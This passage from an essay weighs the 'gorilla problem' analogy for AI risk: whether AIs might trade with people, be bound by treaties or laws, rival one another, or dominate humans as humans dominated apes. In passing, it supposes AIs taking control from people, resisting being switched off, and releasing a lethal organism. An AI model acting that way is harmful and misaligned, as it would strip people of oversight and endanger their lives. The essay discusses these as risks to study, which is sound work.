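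But communication doesn't always lead to trade. A farmer can train a dog to herd sheep in return for food, but the farmer owns the dog and keeps all the earnings. The Batwa could speak, work and bargain as well as anyone, but governments still evicted them from the gorillas' forests, mostly without compensation. A stronger party has a reason to bargain when the weaker one can refuse to cooperate and the refusal would hurt the stronger one. People could refuse to repair power stations or make computer chips, which would seriously threaten an AI that depended on their work, but not one that had its own robots to do it.

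A bargain also has to leave people with enough to live on. An AI would not pay someone more than it would cost to get the same work done by a machine, so people can live from their work only if

cost of living ≤ pay ≤ cost of a machine doing the work

Suppose a person needs $10 a day to live and a machine could do the same work for $1. The AI might still gain from hiring the person, but at no more than $1 a day, and the person would starve. Grace (2026), in *AI*, expects mental work to become far more plentiful and much cheaper, which would lower the most an AI would pay. In her earlier essay, she admits that people might eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to people, because ants can do things that humans can't. She adds that an AI could become very powerful well before it could do everything people do, so people might remain useful in some ways for a while.

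People who can no longer earn a wage could live on rent from land, mines and power stations, much as many retired people live on their savings, but only if AIs respect human property. No logging company has ever paid gorillas rent for their forests, though gorillas lived there long before logging companies existed.

### Laws and treaties

Unlike apes, people who live far apart can agree on common rules. Cocke's example is the ozone layer. Scientists discovered the hole over Antarctica in the 1980s, governments signed a treaty in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that caused it, and the hole should close between 2050 and 2066. In the same way, governments could agree to slow the development of the most advanced AI before it became dominant.

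Cocke compares the difficulty to the prisoner's dilemma. Each player in this game does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both betray than if neither does. A country that kept building AI while the others held back would gain a large advantage. Players who meet repeatedly can do well by cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. Cocke suggests imposing tariffs on countries that break an agreement and lifting them for countries that join one.

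This works only if other countries can still respond after one cheats. A country that secretly built a superintelligence might gain a lead that no tariff could reverse, or lose control of the system and leave no one able to respond. The ozone treaty was easier because a country that cheated gained some cheap refrigerants rather than lasting power over the others. An AI treaty would therefore depend much more on catching cheats early.

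People could also make laws that bind AIs themselves. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose dividing power among four kinds of actor, one of them AI systems. They want institutions that can accommodate powerful AI without giving up democracy or the rule of law. Laws often restrain people who are stronger than their victims, but only because somebody can enforce them. If AIs became stronger than all human police and armies together, people would need some AIs to enforce the law against others.

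### One AI or many

Ngo's phrase "second species" may wrongly suggest that AIs would be united, when their aims could differ as much as those of rival governments. But Carlsmith points out that humans as a group control what happens to chimpanzees, even though no single person or institution rules the world. Many AIs could similarly take control from people without any one of them being in charge.

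Rivalry might still help. People could use AIs they trusted to detect and restrain the others, and AIs that feared one another might prefer to avoid a fight. A reader of the online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* makes the second point with the Hawk–Dove game, which biologists use to explain why a stag will often give way to a rival. Hawks always fight for a prize and doves always give way. If the prize is worth V and losing a fight costs C, which is more than V, the population settles at a stable mixture in which the share of hawks is

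V ÷ C

With a prize worth 2 and an injury that costs 10, only one animal in five will be a hawk.

The game assumes that each side can seriously injure the other. That may be true of two rival AIs, but a superintelligence might have little to fear from people, just as a hunter with a rifle has little to fear from a gorilla. Powerful groups can also keep peace with each other at the expense of weaker ones. In 1884 and 1885, European governments met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming land in Africa, and no African ruler took part.

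War between powerful AIs could leave people worse off, as human war did the gorillas of Kahuzi-Biega, though tourism gave all sides a reason to spare the gorillas in the Virungas. Having several AIs would therefore help people most if at least one powerful AI wanted people alive, or if all the rivals needed something from them. Carlsmith adds that even AIs with fairly different goals might coordinate much better than human groups do, so people could not count on playing them off against each other.

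### Whether "intelligence" explains anything

In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Brock (2026) objects to the whole comparison. He complains that podcast guests ask listeners to imagine being an animal at the mercy of humans before anyone has explained what intelligence means. The image conveys helplessness but doesn't show which abilities would make people helpless before a machine. Speakers then move from a system that is better at some task to one that is smarter in general, and then to one that pursues a future of its own, as if these were the same claim.

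Researchers define intelligence in different ways. Brock cites François Chollet, who defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and Bostrom, who means roughly the ability to find effective means to an end. A system might do well by one definition and badly by the other, and doing well by either wouldn't show that it had interests of its own. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. They expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and worse than people in others, and to combine insight with mistakes that few humans would make.

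Other animals also give reason to doubt that cleverness brings power. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees live alongside leopards and lions, which quite often kill them. If the smarter species generally won, chimpanzees should have dominated these predators long ago. If humans gained their power from something other than cleverness, such as accumulated culture, it is unclear whether a similar gap exists between humans and AI. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who distinguish capability from power and expect people and organisations to stay mostly in control of very capable AI.

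The best answer to Brock is to avoid the word "intelligence". Carlsmith uses it only as shorthand for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and invites readers to substitute the list. He adds that things with many dimensions can still be better or worse overall, as a mansion is better to live in than a shack. The AI systems in his argument must be able to plan, understand power, and outperform the best people at some of the tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering and persuasion. Researchers can test each of these abilities separately.

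A system with uneven abilities could meet these conditions. It might make absurd mistakes in conversation and still be able to break into banks or persuade people to work for it. Conitzer thinks an AI inferior to people in some ways could kill everyone by designing and releasing a lethal organism. The argument also doesn't require the machine to feel anything. As Brock says, a machine could resist being switched off without fearing death, and people would still have trouble switching it off.

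I think Brock is right that the short version of the argument proves nothing about machines. His objection doesn't defeat the longer version, but each step of that version needs evidence about AI, and the comparison with gorillas provides very little of it.

### Ways in which the human position is worse

Humans and gorillas are both mammals. A person who watches a gorilla nurse her infant recognises what she is doing, and this kinship sometimes leads people to spare apes. An AI would not share this ancestry. It might learn something like sympathy from human writing, but people could not assume that it had, as they can assume sympathy in most mammal mothers.

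People killed many apes for meat or to capture their infants for sale. An AI without human appetites would have fewer reasons to kill people deliberately, though it could still harm them as a side effect.

People also depend on the living world in a way that machines may not. They need crops, clean water and a tolerable climate, so destroying every forest would eventually harm them too. An AI would need electricity, materials and cooling, and might do better in dry air without oxygen, because moisture and oxygen corrode metal. But people's dependence on nature has not protected apes much. People can clear a great deal of forest before their own food supply suffers, and they can replace it with plants they use, such as oil palms.

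Speed may matter most. Carlsmith notes that nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run through two billion cycles, about ten million times as many. Signals in optical cables also travel about a million times as fast as those in nerves. Neither figure measures how fast a machine thinks, because a single thought may take an enormous number of steps. But suppose that an AI worked only 100 times as fast as people. In the 30 days that a government took to respond to an emergency, the AI would have

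30 × 100 = 3,000 days

or more than eight years to plan its next move. Gorillas don't face this problem, because a hunter's nerves are about as fast as theirs. Experiments, factories and mines would slow an AI down, since nobody can speed up a chemical reaction or the delivery of steel just by thinking faster.

AIs could also multiply quickly. Raising and training a human expert takes twenty to thirty years, but a computer can copy an AI in minutes if there are enough chips to run the copies.

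### Other animals, other outcomes

The twelve kinds of ape listed at the beginning might look like twelve tests of how a dominant species treats a weaker one. They aren't, because the dominant species was the same each time. Statisticians have a rough formula for how many independent cases *n* related cases are worth. If the average correlation between their outcomes is *r*, the number is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

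With twelve cases and an invented correlation of 0.9, this gives 12 ÷ 10.9, or about 1.1 independent cases. The ape populations therefore amount to little more than one case of how dominant species behave in general. They are more informative about why people spare some apes and not others, because the people, places and laws differed.

Choosing apes also affects the answer, because other animals have fared very differently under humans:

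| Animals | What happened | Main reasons | What this would suggest for people under AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Hundreds of millions, far more than there are wolves | People wanted help and company, and bred dogs to suit them | Comfortable survival, but as altered people |
| Cattle | About 1.5 billion, though their wild ancestor is extinct | People wanted meat, milk and labour | Large numbers, short lives and no freedom |
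| Rats | Spread across most of the world | They breed fast and live on human food and waste | Survival wherever the AI doesn't bother to remove people |
| Mammoths, giant sloths and many other large mammals | Extinct | Hunting, probably together with changes in climate | Extinction that the AI never planned |
| Great apes | Most declining, a few recovering | Hunting and lost forest, offset in places by protection | Small groups that depend on protection |

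Dogs and cattle multiplied because people had a use for them. People could live like dogs only if an AI wanted their company, and it is hard to see why it would need human bodies as farmers need cattle. A species can also be numerous without faring well. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in Poland in 1627, while its descendants became one of the most common large mammals on Earth. Most beef cattle die within a few years, although they could live for about twenty.

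Rats survive even though people try to kill them. Like rats, humans eat almost anything and live almost everywhere, which makes them much harder to wipe out by accident than gorillas. But a rat can have several litters a year, while humans breed nearly as slowly as apes, so steady losses would endanger humans much more than rats. In this respect, humans are more like the large mammals that died out.

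Comparing humans only with living animals leaves out the species that went extinct. Of these, Neanderthals were the most like modern humans. They made tools, used fire and hunted large game. They died out about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe. Researchers disagree about how much competition, climate and the Neanderthals' small numbers contributed. The two groups also interbred, so most people outside Africa get around 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals.
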